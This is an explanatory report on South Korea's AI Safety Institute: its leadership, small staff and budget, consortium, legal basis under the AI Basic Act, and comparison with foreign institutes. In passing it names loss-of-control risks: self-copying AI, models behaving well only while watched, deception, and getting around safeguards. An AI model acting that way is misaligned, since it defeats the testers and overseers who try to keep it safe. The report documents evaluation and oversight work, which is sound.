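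Ha would have brought experience of building large language models, which is scarce in the public sector, but he would also have had a conflict of interest, because Naver's models were among the first the institute was likely to test.

He still joined the government, in a more powerful job. In June 2025, the new president, Lee Jae Myung, made him the first senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning, according to *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (Ahn, 2025). Lee also chose another industry figure, LG AI Research head Bae Kyung-hoon, to lead the science ministry, which oversees the institute.

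### What ETRI could pay

In January 2024, the finance ministry granted the exemption from central limits on staff costs that scientists had been requesting for more than ten years. The finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, said one purpose was to attract "world-renowned scholars". Asia Economy reported at the time that some people saw the exemption as compensation for cuts in research funding.

The plan of 26 June 2024 let the institutes spend their royalties on pay and promised to let them hire eminent scholars without an open competition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Removing Physical Barriers in Research Institutes... Creating a Dynamic Convergence Research Ecosystem*. In return, the ministry would evaluate the institutes every two years from 2026.

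To recruit from the private sector, ETRI would have had to pay something like an executive's salary. Asia Economy made this general point by comparing the 600 million won (about $430,000) paid to Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, with the 300 million won paid to the head of the Institute for Basic Science. Neither salary matches this case exactly. The Institute for Basic Science has its own founding law and stayed on the list of public institutions, so the new freedoms did not cover it. Ha ran only one part of Naver and probably earned less than Choi.

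ETRI could easily have afforded to raise one director's salary from 300 million won to 600 million. The increase would have taken less than 1 percent of its royalties, which averaged about 34 billion won a year, although ETRI presumably had other uses for the money.

A salary that high could have been awkward inside ETRI, because the director of one division would have earned more than Bang, the head of the whole organization. But South Korea's space agency had set a precedent in 2024, when it recruited John Lee to lead its missions on better terms than its chief, Yoon Young-bin, had.

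The detailed regulations for the June plan took effect in February 2025, twelve weeks after Kim's appointment. Asia Economy reported that they created a category of "National Specially Appointed Researchers", whom an institute can hire for three years without open competition, on a separate pay scale and regardless of retirement age. Kim's term is also three years, but ETRI cannot have hired him in this category because it did not exist yet.

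### How the government filled the post

The next public mention of the search came on 18 October 2024, when the ministry presented its plan for the institute and said that "procedures are underway" to hire a director with expertise in AI. It announced Kim's appointment 25 days later. His term runs until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024).

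The timing was probably related to the international network's first meeting, which began in San Francisco eight days after the announcement. MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that the ministry said Kim would lead South Korea's participation in international cooperation on AI safety. Without a director, South Korea would have had to send an official or an ETRI manager to represent an institute that had not opened.

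Most of the selection procedure has to be inferred. Before February 2025, government-funded institutes generally had to recruit through open competition, so ETRI most likely advertised the job and chose among applicants, unless it treated the June plan as permission to make an exception. In an open competition, Ha would have had to apply for the post and could not simply have been given it by Bang.

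It is also unclear who made the final choice. ETRI employs the institute's staff, which suggests that Bang made it, but the ministry announced the appointment and had been planning the institute since the spring. The ministry probably had at least a veto.

Neither body seems to have published the number of applicants, a shortlist, the names of the selection panel or Kim's salary. There is also no public account of whether ETRI offered Ha the job. He may have turned it down or never seriously considered it. Pay is an obvious possible reason, since ETRI would presumably have found a professor's salary much easier to match than a Naver executive's, but that evidence is only circumstantial.

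### Kim's career

The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) spells Kim's given name Myuhng-joo, while other publications use Myung-joo or Myuhng-Ju. According to Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*, he earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Seoul National University and has worked on computer security and digital ethics for more than 30 years.

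His work on ethics began with the internet, and in 2012 he helped found the Korea Society of Internet Ethics, later becoming its president. From 2016 he took on advisory roles, including chair of the AI Ethics Policy Forum. Since 2019 he has led a research centre, Right AI with Security & Ethics (RAISE).

He is best known in the field for introducing the Seoul PACT, which the institute calls the country's first declaration of AI ethics. PACT stands for publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Controllability is the closest of the four to the concerns of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, where governments worried about AI systems escaping human oversight.

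The government had also appointed Kim as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD group where governments and specialists discuss AI policy, and he had helped draft the AI Basic Act. So he already knew many of the officials and foreign counterparts the institute would have to work with, which must have helped because he had a week to prepare for San Francisco.

Kim's biography lists several other current posts, including vice-chair of the Korea Copyright Commission and president of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence and Ethics. It mentions no work on building or testing frontier models. Computer security is useful preparation for such testing, since security researchers also look for ways to make a system misbehave, but Kim would still have to rely on colleagues for much of the technical work, and the institute had very few staff at first.

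The first heads of the British, American and Japanese institutes had not come from frontier AI laboratories either. Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's institute, was a technology investor, and Oliver Ilott, its director, was a civil servant. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, was a lawyer who had advised the White House on economic policy. Akiko Murakami, the first head of Japan's institute, had been a language-technology researcher at IBM and then a data executive at the insurer Sompo Japan.

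### "Not a regulatory agency"

Kim described the job mainly as helping Korean companies. "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", he told reporters on opening day, according to Asia Economy. He promised that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles when they expanded abroad. He also hoped that parliament would pass the AI Basic Act and that it would be compatible with the EU's AI Act, so that complying with one would make it easier to comply with the other.

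In January 2025 he compared himself to a "Sherpa" who would help companies overcome the barriers to offering AI services worldwide. On its website, the institute describes itself more broadly as a sherpa for the public, finding a safe path so that people can use AI with confidence.

These two roles often fit together. In the January interview, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, Kim argued that even AI companies do not fully understand the dangers in their systems. He planned to work with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao on a system for finding, analysing and reducing these risks. If the institute tells a company that its chatbot will write malware for someone with no hacking skills, the company can fix the problem before launch, which also benefits its customers.

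The roles conflict when a company doesn't want to fix the problem. Kim said the institute would keep its test results confidential, as Britain's often did. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also removes the public pressure that might make them act on a bad result, and that pressure is a large part of the influence an institute without legal powers has.

The line between collaborator and regulator was also less clear than Kim's slogan suggested. By January, parliament had passed the AI Basic Act, and Kim was working on criteria for what counts as "advanced" or "high-impact" AI under the law, as well as guidelines for companies. High-impact systems carry extra legal duties, and although the ministry enforces the law, anyone who helps write the criteria has some influence over which companies those duties apply to.

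### Kim in 2026

Kim was still director nearly two years after the opening, despite changes of president and science minister. The state think tank KDI identified him as the institute's executive director in May 2026. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, 김 (2026) interviewed him for the news site ZDNet Korea on 19 November, ahead of the institute's second anniversary.

He still insisted that the institute does not approve or stop the release of AI models. It assesses risks and supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions. He also remained protective of companies. He said Korean testing should not add to their burdens, and he wanted other countries to accept its results so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each market.

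By then, Kim was more open about the limits of relying on companies' goodwill. He told 김 that companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to test something. Getting access to new models before release was therefore one of the main tasks ahead, and he wanted to secure it through diplomacy and formal rules as well as better testing skills.

He also proposed procedures for reporting accidents. Investigators would need logs of the user's instructions and the AI's actions to establish whether the person or the system was at fault. Kim wanted the institute to receive this information even for accidents abroad, if they harmed users in South Korea. A foreign company would have little reason to hand over such records voluntarily, so the proposal probably requires a legal obligation.

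Kim had also broadened his view of whom the institute serves. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as deleting files or making payments, can harm people who have never used AI. He wanted a person to approve any action that would be hard to undo, and a second AI to monitor the agent while it works. The institute planned to open a website, possibly in early 2027, where the public could report harm and get information or a referral to the responsible agency.

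He did not think the institute could do all the testing itself. Judging whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it makes teenagers addicted, so he wanted specialist companies to do some of the testing and the institute to help them reach an international standard. His term ends in November 2027.

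## What opened on 27 November 2024, and what was it set up to do?

South Korea opened a small research and testing body with no power over the companies whose AI it was meant to test. Its remit was very wide, from chatbots that make things up to superintelligence. The institute had no basis in law when it opened. The National Assembly passed a law to provide one a month later, and since January 2026 that law has also put new duties on AI companies. But the science ministry enforces those duties, and the institute still needs a company's consent to test its model.

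### The ceremony in Pangyo

Ryu Gwang-jun, head of the science ministry's science and technology innovation office, attended the opening, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Other officials there included Lee Kyung-woo, the president's secretary for AI and digital affairs, and Yeom Jae-ho, vice-chair of the National AI Committee. More than 40 people came from companies, universities and research institutes, including the chief technology officer of the telecoms company KT and the head of the AI institute at KAIST, a leading science university.

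Kim Myuhng-joo, the new director, promised the guests policies and technologies to assess the risks of AI and prevent or minimise them. He told reporters afterwards that, as a first research topic, South Korea would join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI models answer the same question differently in different languages and cultural settings, The Korea Times reported. The ministers at the Seoul summit had asked for tests that account for such differences.

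### Three kinds of risk

The ministry asked the institute to deal with the technical limits of AI, human misuse and loss of control. In its report from the ceremony, Asia Business Daily gave examples of each:

- Technical limits: malfunctions, bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.
- Human misuse: harmful information, hacking and deepfakes.
- Loss of control: AI that copies itself, AI weapons and superintelligence.

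The ministries had used almost the same grouping in their April initiative. SPRi covered the same topics in July: inaccurate answers, models whose results nobody can interpret, deepfakes, cyberattacks and experts' warnings that a superintelligence could threaten human existence.

Each kind of risk needs a different test. To measure hallucinations, testers can ask questions with known answers and count the mistakes. That doesn't work for misuse, because a model can help a criminal without making any mistakes. Testers have to pose as criminals and see how much help the model gives them. Loss of control is the hardest to test, since a model might behave well only while it seems to be under observation. Testers have to give it a realistic task, with tools and some freedom, and watch for deception or attempts to get around its limits.

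The categories overlap, though. If someone gets past a chatbot's safeguards and obtains instructions for making a poison, that is both misuse and a technical failure. AI weapons are an odd fit under loss of control because armies generally use weapons on purpose, so the concern is presumably weapons that choose their own targets.

### The three sections and their tasks

The October plan's three goals for the institute were to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, develop safety policy and systems, and help Korean AI companies make their products safe. Asia Economy also reported a grander vision of "a global AI safety hub representing the Asia-Pacific region". Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* repeats this vision. No other government in the region appears to have asked South Korea to represent it, and Japan and Singapore already had institutes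 of their own.

The institute divided the work among three sections, with a fourth for research support. The policy and international collaboration section has the longest list of tasks, which Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* sets out. Its staff study other countries' rules, help draft and review the agreements that governments sign at AI summits, and work with the safety subcommittee of the National AI Committee. They also advise companies on foreign regulations and certificates.

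The section is also supposed to assess how AI will affect the economy, employment and the environment, and to look for weaknesses that AI creates in the country's infrastructure and work out countermeasures. Either task could occupy a whole organisation. In addition, the section is supposed to run an information system on what AI models can do, what has gone wrong with them and how developers can reduce the risks.

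The evaluation section, officially the AI Safety Framework Section, decides what to test for and how. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*, the section begins by defining the risks that need attention at the national level. The two examples given there, chemical or biological weapons and AI that escapes human oversight, are the ones ministers had singled out in May.

For each risk, the section develops what it calls a framework of indicators, standards and methods. For a model that might help with biological weapons, an indicator could be the share of dangerous questions it answers correctly. The standard would set how high that share can go before it becomes a concern. The method would include who writes the questions and how hard the testers try to get around the model's safeguards. The section also builds the datasets and software for these tests.

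The institute promises to "develop and share a reliable evaluation framework for the model" if a technology could pose serious risks.

The research section works on the technology itself. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research* divides its work into present and future problems. The present problems are bias, explaining how AI systems reach their decisions, defending against cyberattacks and detecting deepfakes. For the future, the section plans research on alignment and on "strategies for coexistence" with more advanced AI. The page does not explain what coexistence would involve.

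CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* lists evaluation, policy research, technology, standards and international cooperation among the institute's responsibilities and questions whether it has the capacity for them all. I also think some of the tasks belong elsewhere. An economics institute is better placed to study AI's effect on jobs, whereas hardly anyone else in the South Korean government could test a frontier model.

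### How the sections could handle deepfakes

All three sections have a part in dealing with deepfakes, for example, which were already an urgent problem in South Korea. In 2024, users of the messaging app Telegram had used AI to make sexually explicit images, mostly of underage girls. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the security analyst Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) describes the scandal as one of several that built up public concern about AI. On opening day, Kim said that the government had already set aside money for deepfake countermeasures in 2025 and that the institute would carry out related safety evaluations.

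The policy section would probably start with the rules. It could compare how other countries require companies to label AI-generated images, advise the National AI Committee on what South Korea should require, and tell a Korean company what it must do before selling an image generator in Europe. It could also collect incident reports, which would show the other two sections how people are using the technology.

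The evaluation section could then test the image generators. Its staff might write several hundred requests in Korean for sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, including requests that disguise their purpose, and count how many a model refuses. They could also test watermarks, the hidden signals that some developers put into generated images. A watermark is not much use if cropping the picture or taking a screenshot removes it, so the testers would try both and check whether it survives.

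The research section would work on detecting the many deepfakes that have no watermark. This is difficult because even an accurate detector can flag more genuine videos than fake ones. For example, suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fake videos and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. If a platform runs it on 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, it will flag 95 fakes and 999 genuine videos. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged videos would be fake, so the platform couldn't simply delete every flagged video.

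The evaluation section therefore has to report both error rates when it tests a detector, and it should use a realistic mix of videos. A company's claim of "95 percent accuracy" may be true even if its product is nearly useless without human reviewers.

The institute can't take a deepfake off the internet or punish the person who made it. For sexual deepfakes, that is the job of the police and the courts. Helen Lee writes that people who make them intending to distribute them face up to five years in prison and a fine of about 50 million won ($33,000). The institute also can't do much about a model that people have already downloaded and run on their own computers, because there is no company to persuade.

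### The consortium

On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum of understanding that created the Korea AI Safety Consortium. The members included Naver, Kakao, KT, Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University. The published list has 25 names because it includes the AI Safety Institute.

The signatories agreed to cooperate on policy research, evaluation, and research and development. They planned to develop and try out safety frameworks together and to prepare for international rules. Kim said that each signatory presented what it could contribute and that the members would share solutions so that safety regulations did not become obstacles.

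A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent and not legally enforceable. Neither Asia Business Daily nor The Korea Times reported any promise by the members to submit their models for testing, share records of accidents, contribute money or delay a product that failed a test. A company could apparently join and attend the meetings without ever giving the institute access to an unreleased model.

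The consortium could still be useful. Korea AISI's *Collaboration* describes small projects in which a few members work on one problem in depth, which is probably more productive than getting two dozen organisations to agree on a common text. For example, a university with a new method for testing whether a model is biased could try it on a Kakao chatbot.

The institute also proposed to link the consortium with the government and with the international network of safety institutes, which had held its first meeting a week earlier. The consortium would contribute its research to international discussions and help make different countries' tests compatible. In South Korea, the consortium would report to the government and advise it on technology and policy, and the government would give the consortium policy direction.

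That arrangement gives AI companies a say in the safety policy that will apply to them. This is hard to avoid because the companies have most of the expertise. The universities in the consortium can partly offset the companies' influence, but those that want to do research with Naver or Kakao have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

More seriously, the consortium's 24 members were all domestic, according to Asia Business Daily. The much larger American consortium included Google, OpenAI and Meta, ZUM News reported. Those companies were building some of the most capable models in the world, which Koreans also use. The Korean consortium gave the institute no new way to access those models.

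### What the institute could not do

The institute could not license an AI model, forbid its release or fine its developer. It also could not make a company hand over a model. This last limit mattered most for its daily work, because it could not test a model without access to it.

There is a decent case for setting up the institute without legal powers. Companies have more reason to show their problems to a body that can't punish them. A new institute also needs to learn from the engineers who build the models, and companies are likely to send lawyers instead if they expect a fine rather than help. Legal powers might not have achieved much against foreign developers, at least at first. A company in California could have refused to cooperate and perhaps kept its newest model out of South Korea for a while.

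Kim also thought that companies would benefit. In December 2024 he argued that they should deal with foreign regulation and certification from the research and development stage, ZUM News reported. This is reasonable because some mistakes are hard to fix later. For example, a developer that kept no record of its training data will struggle to produce one when a foreign regulator asks for it.

He had already raised a more ambitious idea with European officials in San Francisco. Korean companies that complied with South Korea's AI laws might get an exemption from some of the rules when they entered the European market. The exemption would give companies a powerful incentive to cooperate with the institute. But European regulators would have to trust the institute's results, and they might reasonably ask how often those results are unfavorable to Korean companies.

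The obvious weakness of a voluntary system is that the institute could get reassuring results without testing the most dangerous models. Developers that have taken care over safety have little to fear from a test and may even want one for their reputation, but those that have skimped on safety or are rushing to beat a competitor can decline.

Two years of practice suggest that this is a real problem. Kim admitted in a November 2026 interview that companies do not invite an evaluation just because the institute wants one. He said the institute had still managed to do some evaluations. For example, it had tested models from a government project to develop Korean foundation models, and had taken part in checks before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use.

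All three had particular reasons to agree. Companies in a government project can hardly refuse a government test, Kakao was a founding member of the consortium, and parliament is part of the state. The list includes no unreleased model from a leading American or Chinese developer. It may not be complete, but Kim was talking about the institute's achievements and would probably have mentioned such a test.

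He has also tried to give companies better reasons to come. The institute has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could use its computers and testing tools. If an AI agent did something destructive during a test, the damage could not spread to other systems. The facility may attract smaller companies, which can't afford their own, but it would do little to persuade OpenAI or Google, which already have theirs.

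### What the AI Basic Act added

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, 29 days after the institute opened. The Act combined 19 bills, according to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and took effect on 22 January 2026. The institute therefore operated for almost 14 months without a legal basis of its own in force.

Article 12 of the Act covers the institute. The OECD summarises the institute's role as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI, and the English translation quoted in CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* also refers to "protecting people's lives". Helen Lee says the institute's job under the Act is to "research and analyze AI safety-related risks and cooperation". The institute was already doing similar work.

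The translation comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In its introduction, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* says that the law "establishes" the institute, which is a little misleading because the institute was already open. A legal basis was still worth having. A minister who sets up a division of ETRI by administrative decision can presumably close it the same way, but abolishing a body named in an Act of parliament is at least more awkward. The previous article of the Act provides for an AI policy centre, which Lee found the government had still not set up in July 2026. The safety institute might have waited as long if the ministry had not opened it first.

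Other parts of the Act matter more for the institute. According to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, Article 32 requires companies whose AI systems use a very large amount of computing power to carry out safety duties and submit the results to the science minister. The ministry's draft decree of September 2025 set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers do. This must be the total used to train a model, because no computer can do anywhere near that many in a second.

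Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that officials called these duties for frontier AI a world first. The claim is doubtful, since the EU had begun applying its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025.

The minister can also compel companies, which risk a fine if they defy a corrective order or refuse a government inspection, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the same minister is responsible for operating the institute. So the ministry could order an inspection and ask the institute's engineers for technical help, which a company might find harder to refuse. That would bring the institute closer to regulation than Kim's descriptions suggest, even though the ministry would issue the order.

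| | Opening day | Since 22 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's legal basis | None of its own | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act |
| Safety duties for the largest AI systems | None under the Act | Companies report to the science minister |
| Fines | None under the Act | Up to 30 million won, but suspended for at least a year |
| The institute's own power to demand a model | None | None |

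The fines are too small to deter a large company. The maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with 35 million euros under the EU's AI Act. The ministry also promised not to impose any for at least a year after the Korean Act took effect, so companies face no fines before late January 2027. Lee argues for higher penalties and a phased timetable instead of a longer grace period.

She uses deepfakes to show how little the Act does for victims. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would only require xAI to label the images as AI-generated, which does not help a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude photograph of her. If xAI didn't label them, it would risk a fine of up to 30 million won.

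### What the Act left open

The Act did not separate the institute from ETRI, so the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon called for an amendment in September 2026. The ministry dealt with some of the practical details in its decree. The November 2025 draft included provisions on designating and operating the institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. Because a decree is easier to change than a law, the ministry keeps considerable control over how the institute works.

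Access to models before release is also unresolved. Kim named it as a task still ahead ten months after the Act took effect, so the Act had probably not given him what he needed.

Another question is which models are dangerous enough for special treatment. The sponsors of the August 2026 bill on high-risk models argued that the Act contains only general provisions on "high-impact" AI and lacks a proper system for managing high-risk models, 안 reported. They overstated this slightly, because Article 32 covers the largest systems. But it identifies them by how much computing power they use, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. A smaller model trained on the right biological data could be more dangerous than a huge one that mostly writes emails, and finding out requires testing both.

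## How many people and how much money did it start with?

The institute opened with eight ETRI employees on secondment and planned to grow to about 30 staff. By mid-2025 it had 14. There does not seem to be a reliable public figure for its budget in late 2024 or in 2025, but its 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won (about $6 million).

### Plans and headcounts

Most of the published staff numbers were targets, and only three are counts of people actually working there.

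| Date | Number | What it covers | Plan or fact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 10, plus secondees from other organisations | ETRI staff at the opening | Plan | Asia Economy |
| October 2024 | About 20 more | Later additions | Plan | Asia Economy |
| 27 November 2024 | 8 | ETRI staff on secondment | Fact | Asia Business Daily |
| 27 November 2024 | 18 | Staff by January 2025 | Plan | Asia Business Daily |
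| 27 November 2024 | About 30 | Eventual size | Plan | Asia Business Daily |
| Mid-2025 | 14 | Whole institute | Fact | CSIS |
| September 2026 | 7 | Evaluation office only | Fact | 김 |
| 2026 | No public figure found | Whole institute | – | – |

The October and November plans agree on a final size of about 30 people, made up of ten ETRI employees and about 20 additional people. Asia Economy's English article says the additional people would join "after 2025", which probably means "from 2025 onwards", because the institute was already aiming for 18 people by January 2025.

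The figure of 14 comes from Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim, who wrote for CSIS soon after the June 2025 presidential election. They did not say whether it included people on loan from other organisations. If it did, the institute's permanent staff was even smaller.

The 2026 count of seven people covers only the institute's evaluation section, so it does not show that staffing fell from 14 to seven.

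### Eight instead of ten

No public source seems to explain why the institute opened with eight ETRI employees when the ministry had planned for ten. The simplest explanation is that two transfers were not finished in time. Alternatively, the ministry may have counted differently in October, for example by including the director.

Ten people would have been only about 0.5% of ETRI's researchers. But it may have been hard to find ten who knew something about AI safety and were willing to work in Pangyo.

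The later hiring shortfall was more serious. The institute planned to add ten people between its opening and January 2025. If the two counts are comparable, it added six in a little over six months. At that pace it would have reached 30 towards the end of 2026, but no published total shows whether it did.

The institute missed its opening target by two and was still four short of its January target about five months after the deadline. The published plans gave no date for the target of 30, so it is harder to say that the institute missed that one.

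### Why hiring was slow

Neither ETRI nor the science ministry seems to have given a reason. Either could have capped the number of posts even after the finance ministry lifted its central limits, but there is no public evidence of this.

Competition for specialists is a more likely cause. On its careers page, the Korea AI Safety Institute asks for experience in testing large language models, bypassing their safeguards and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). It also wants English good enough for technical discussions. Anyone with all these skills could probably get a job at Naver or abroad.

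To widen its pool of applicants, the institute invites people who have worked on safety-critical software, nuclear systems or healthcare to apply. This is a good idea, since an engineer from a nuclear plant knows a lot about showing that a complicated system is safe, but they would still need time to learn how language models fail.

The institute's salaries do not seem to be public, so the best evidence on pay comes from another part of the science ministry. In July 2026 the ministry set up a unit to build AI services for the public and advertised 26 specialist posts. *개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복* (서, 2026), an article on the news site iNews24, reports that the ministry selected 11 people, four withdrew, and it expected to end up with seven.

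The normal salary ceiling was below 100 million won (about $67,000) for 23 of the 26 posts. 서 cites the recruitment platform Wanted Lab, which put the average salary of AI developers with more than 12 years' experience at 107 million won in early 2025. Bonuses at large companies can bring the total to 200 million won. The ministry was therefore asking many experienced developers to take a pay cut and, unsurprisingly, four of the 11 changed their minds.

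The comparison is imperfect because that unit had to use civil-service pay scales, whereas ETRI has its own. The government had also relaxed the rules in June 2024 to help public research institutes recruit, so ETRI could probably offer more than the ministry did. But it was recruiting in the same market, and for a narrower specialism.

There may also be too few specialists to hire at any salary. Park Ji-hwan, the head of the Korean company ThinkforBL, told 김 that South Korea has public programmes to train people in AI, semiconductors and security, but none with a full curriculum for AI reliability. Park has an interest in saying this because his company sells such training. If he is right, higher pay would mainly help the institute hire people away from other Korean employers, at least for the first few years.

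Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker who wants to separate the institute from ETRI, blames its position there. But the ministry's unit did not report to a research institute and still filled barely a quarter of its posts, so independence alone would probably not have helped much.

### The missing first budgets

The institute almost certainly had no separate line in the original 2024 state budget, because the National Assembly passed that budget in December 2023, five months before President Yoon announced the plan. The money for its first five weeks presumably came from ETRI's existing funds or from a ministry programme.

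Those weeks may not have cost much. The eight employees were on secondment from ETRI, which was already paying their salaries. The extra costs would have been mostly the director, the office in Pangyo and some equipment.

The lack of a funding figure for 2025 matters more, since that was the institute's first full year. On opening day the director, Kim Myuhng-joo, mentioned money for work on deepfakes, but Asia Business Daily did not give the amount or the institute's share, and several other bodies also work on deepfakes.

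The ministry had no spending classed as "AI safety and trust" until 2024, according to ministry data cited in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). That year it budgeted 36 won for AI performance and infrastructure for every won on safety and trust, but this ratio doesn't show how much the institute received.

In October 2025, Kim said the institute would use "sharply increased funding in 2026" to expand its testing, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). He also wanted to work more closely with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that evaluates AI models and supplies training data for them.

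Kim gave that interview before the Assembly voted on the 2026 budget, so he was presumably talking about the government's proposal. "Sharply increased" could mean that the budget doubled or that it grew fivefold, so any estimate of the earlier budget based on the 2026 figure would be a guess.

### What does the 8.9 billion won cover?

The 2026 figure comes from documents that the ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon. Kim's September 2026 article, which published the figure, does not specify whether the 8.9 billion won covers running costs, research projects or both.

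Whether the 8.9 billion won budget includes staff pay makes a big difference to what the institute can do. Suppose it had 30 people who each cost 100 million won a year. If the budget includes their pay, that takes a third of it. If ETRI pays them from another account, the whole budget is available for research, computers and outside contracts.

South Korea's institute has a 2026 budget equal to about 1 percent of ETRI's research and development budget at the end of 2023, which was $560 million according to MWC Barcelona. Britain's institute had more than ten times as much as South Korea's in 2026.

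### Six testers and five servers

Lee's documents also showed that the evaluation office had seven employees in September 2026. Only six of them tested models, and the other dealt with laws and norms.

Those six people test for hacking, biological risks and weak safeguards. If they divided the work evenly, two would work on each, and a single illness or resignation could halve the country's capacity to test for biological risks.

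The institute had five GPU servers, the powerful computers that run large AI models, and rented two of them from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to properly test models with trillions of parameters.

By a rough calculation, five servers could run only two copies of a one-trillion-parameter model at a time. Each copy needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so one copy would need two servers. 김 does not report which chips the institute has, and newer ones hold more.

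The shortage does not affect tests of models that a company lets testers use over the internet, because those models run on the company's computers. The institute needs its own servers mainly for models that anyone can download, and for versions without safeguards, which Lee's office also said the institute could not test adequately.

In his November 2026 interview, Kim said that testing is also becoming more expensive and needs more computing power. Testers now have to see whether an AI agent can find a weakness in a system, get in and reach its target, because giving a model separate security puzzles is no longer enough. Each attempt takes longer, and testers have to repeat it because an agent may fail once and succeed the next time.

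The institute shares some of its work with others. It has studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research institute, and on 12 November 2026 it and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers from the public who report AI errors and risks. The volunteers may notice problems that six specialists would miss, especially in everyday Korean. But the institute has to verify their reports before using them or passing them on to companies, which adds work for a small staff.

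### The 2027 budget

The institute's own budget for 2027 does not seem to be public. The closest figure is the 27.4 billion won (about $18 million) the government proposed for the ministry's entire AI safety and trust programme, which covers safety testing, red teaming, deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments. Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, presented the figure at the annual parliamentary audit on 6 October 2026.

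박 reports that this was 36 percent more than in 2026, which implies about 20 billion won for the programme that year. The institute's 8.9 billion won may not have grown by the same percentage in 2027, because the extra money could have gone to other projects.

The ministry planned to spend 6.15 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times as much as on safety and trust. That ratio is less worrying than it sounds, because data centres are expensive and testing a model needn't cost as much as building it. The growth rates are more worrying, because spending on performance and infrastructure was due to rise by 116 percent, more than three times as fast as spending on safety. The institute could therefore have many more Korean models to test without a matching increase in staff.

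Lee Ju-hee asked whether the government was only pressing the accelerator on AI. The science ministry said it would announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

The Assembly held its budget session on 2 December. The next day, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, put the government's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won, about the same as in the October proposal. Industry representatives and academics wanted the government to be an early buyer of Korean AI, so that the money would help domestic companies grow.

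The proposal included 3.85 trillion won for more GPU servers, which is over 400 times the safety institute's budget for 2026.

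## How did its resources compare with those of the British, American and Japanese institutes?

South Korea's institute has had far fewer people and much less money than Britain's from the start, and in 2026 the British budget was almost 14 times as large. The American and Japanese institutes also had more money, but how much more is unclear. American sources give a lower figure for the American budget than a Korean lawmaker did, and Japan's budget also pays for other work, such as research on robot safety.

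### At the opening in late 2024

On the day the Korean institute opened, Asia Business Daily reported that the British institute had about 130 staff. The British government does not seem to have published that number, but it is plausible, because SPRi counted about 100 staff in January 2024, including some 30 technical specialists, and the institute was still hiring.

The British institute had about 16 times as many staff as the eight people who started work in Pangyo, and a little over four times as many as the 30 or so that South Korea eventually wanted. The second ratio is a better guide to the Korean government's plans, because the first compares a year-old institute with one on its first day.

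The budgets are harder to compare. TIME gave the British institute's funding as £100 million ($127 million), around ten times the American budget. But that was an initial investment, not an annual budget, according to the Centre for Future Generations, which said the government had also promised to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. At that rate, £100 million would last about 18 months, so it can't have been all the money the institute had until 2030, although a table in the centre's briefing gives that impression.

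The American institute could receive at most $10 million for 2024/25. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) that this was only about a quarter of what the broadcaster Fox paid the former quarterback Tom Brady each year. It also warned that the international figures were not directly comparable, because the United States invested far more in AI than any other country with a safety institute.

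The best official check on these numbers is *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) for strengthening the Japanese institute. It listed £100 million as Britain's initial budget and $10 million as the American budget for 2024. It put the American staff at about 30, with a target of 80.

In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations listed the budget of Japan's institute as "unclear". The Cabinet Office later put it at 380 million yen (about $2.5 million), from that fiscal year's supplementary budget. There does not seem to be a public headcount for late 2024, but the institute had about 30 people a year later.

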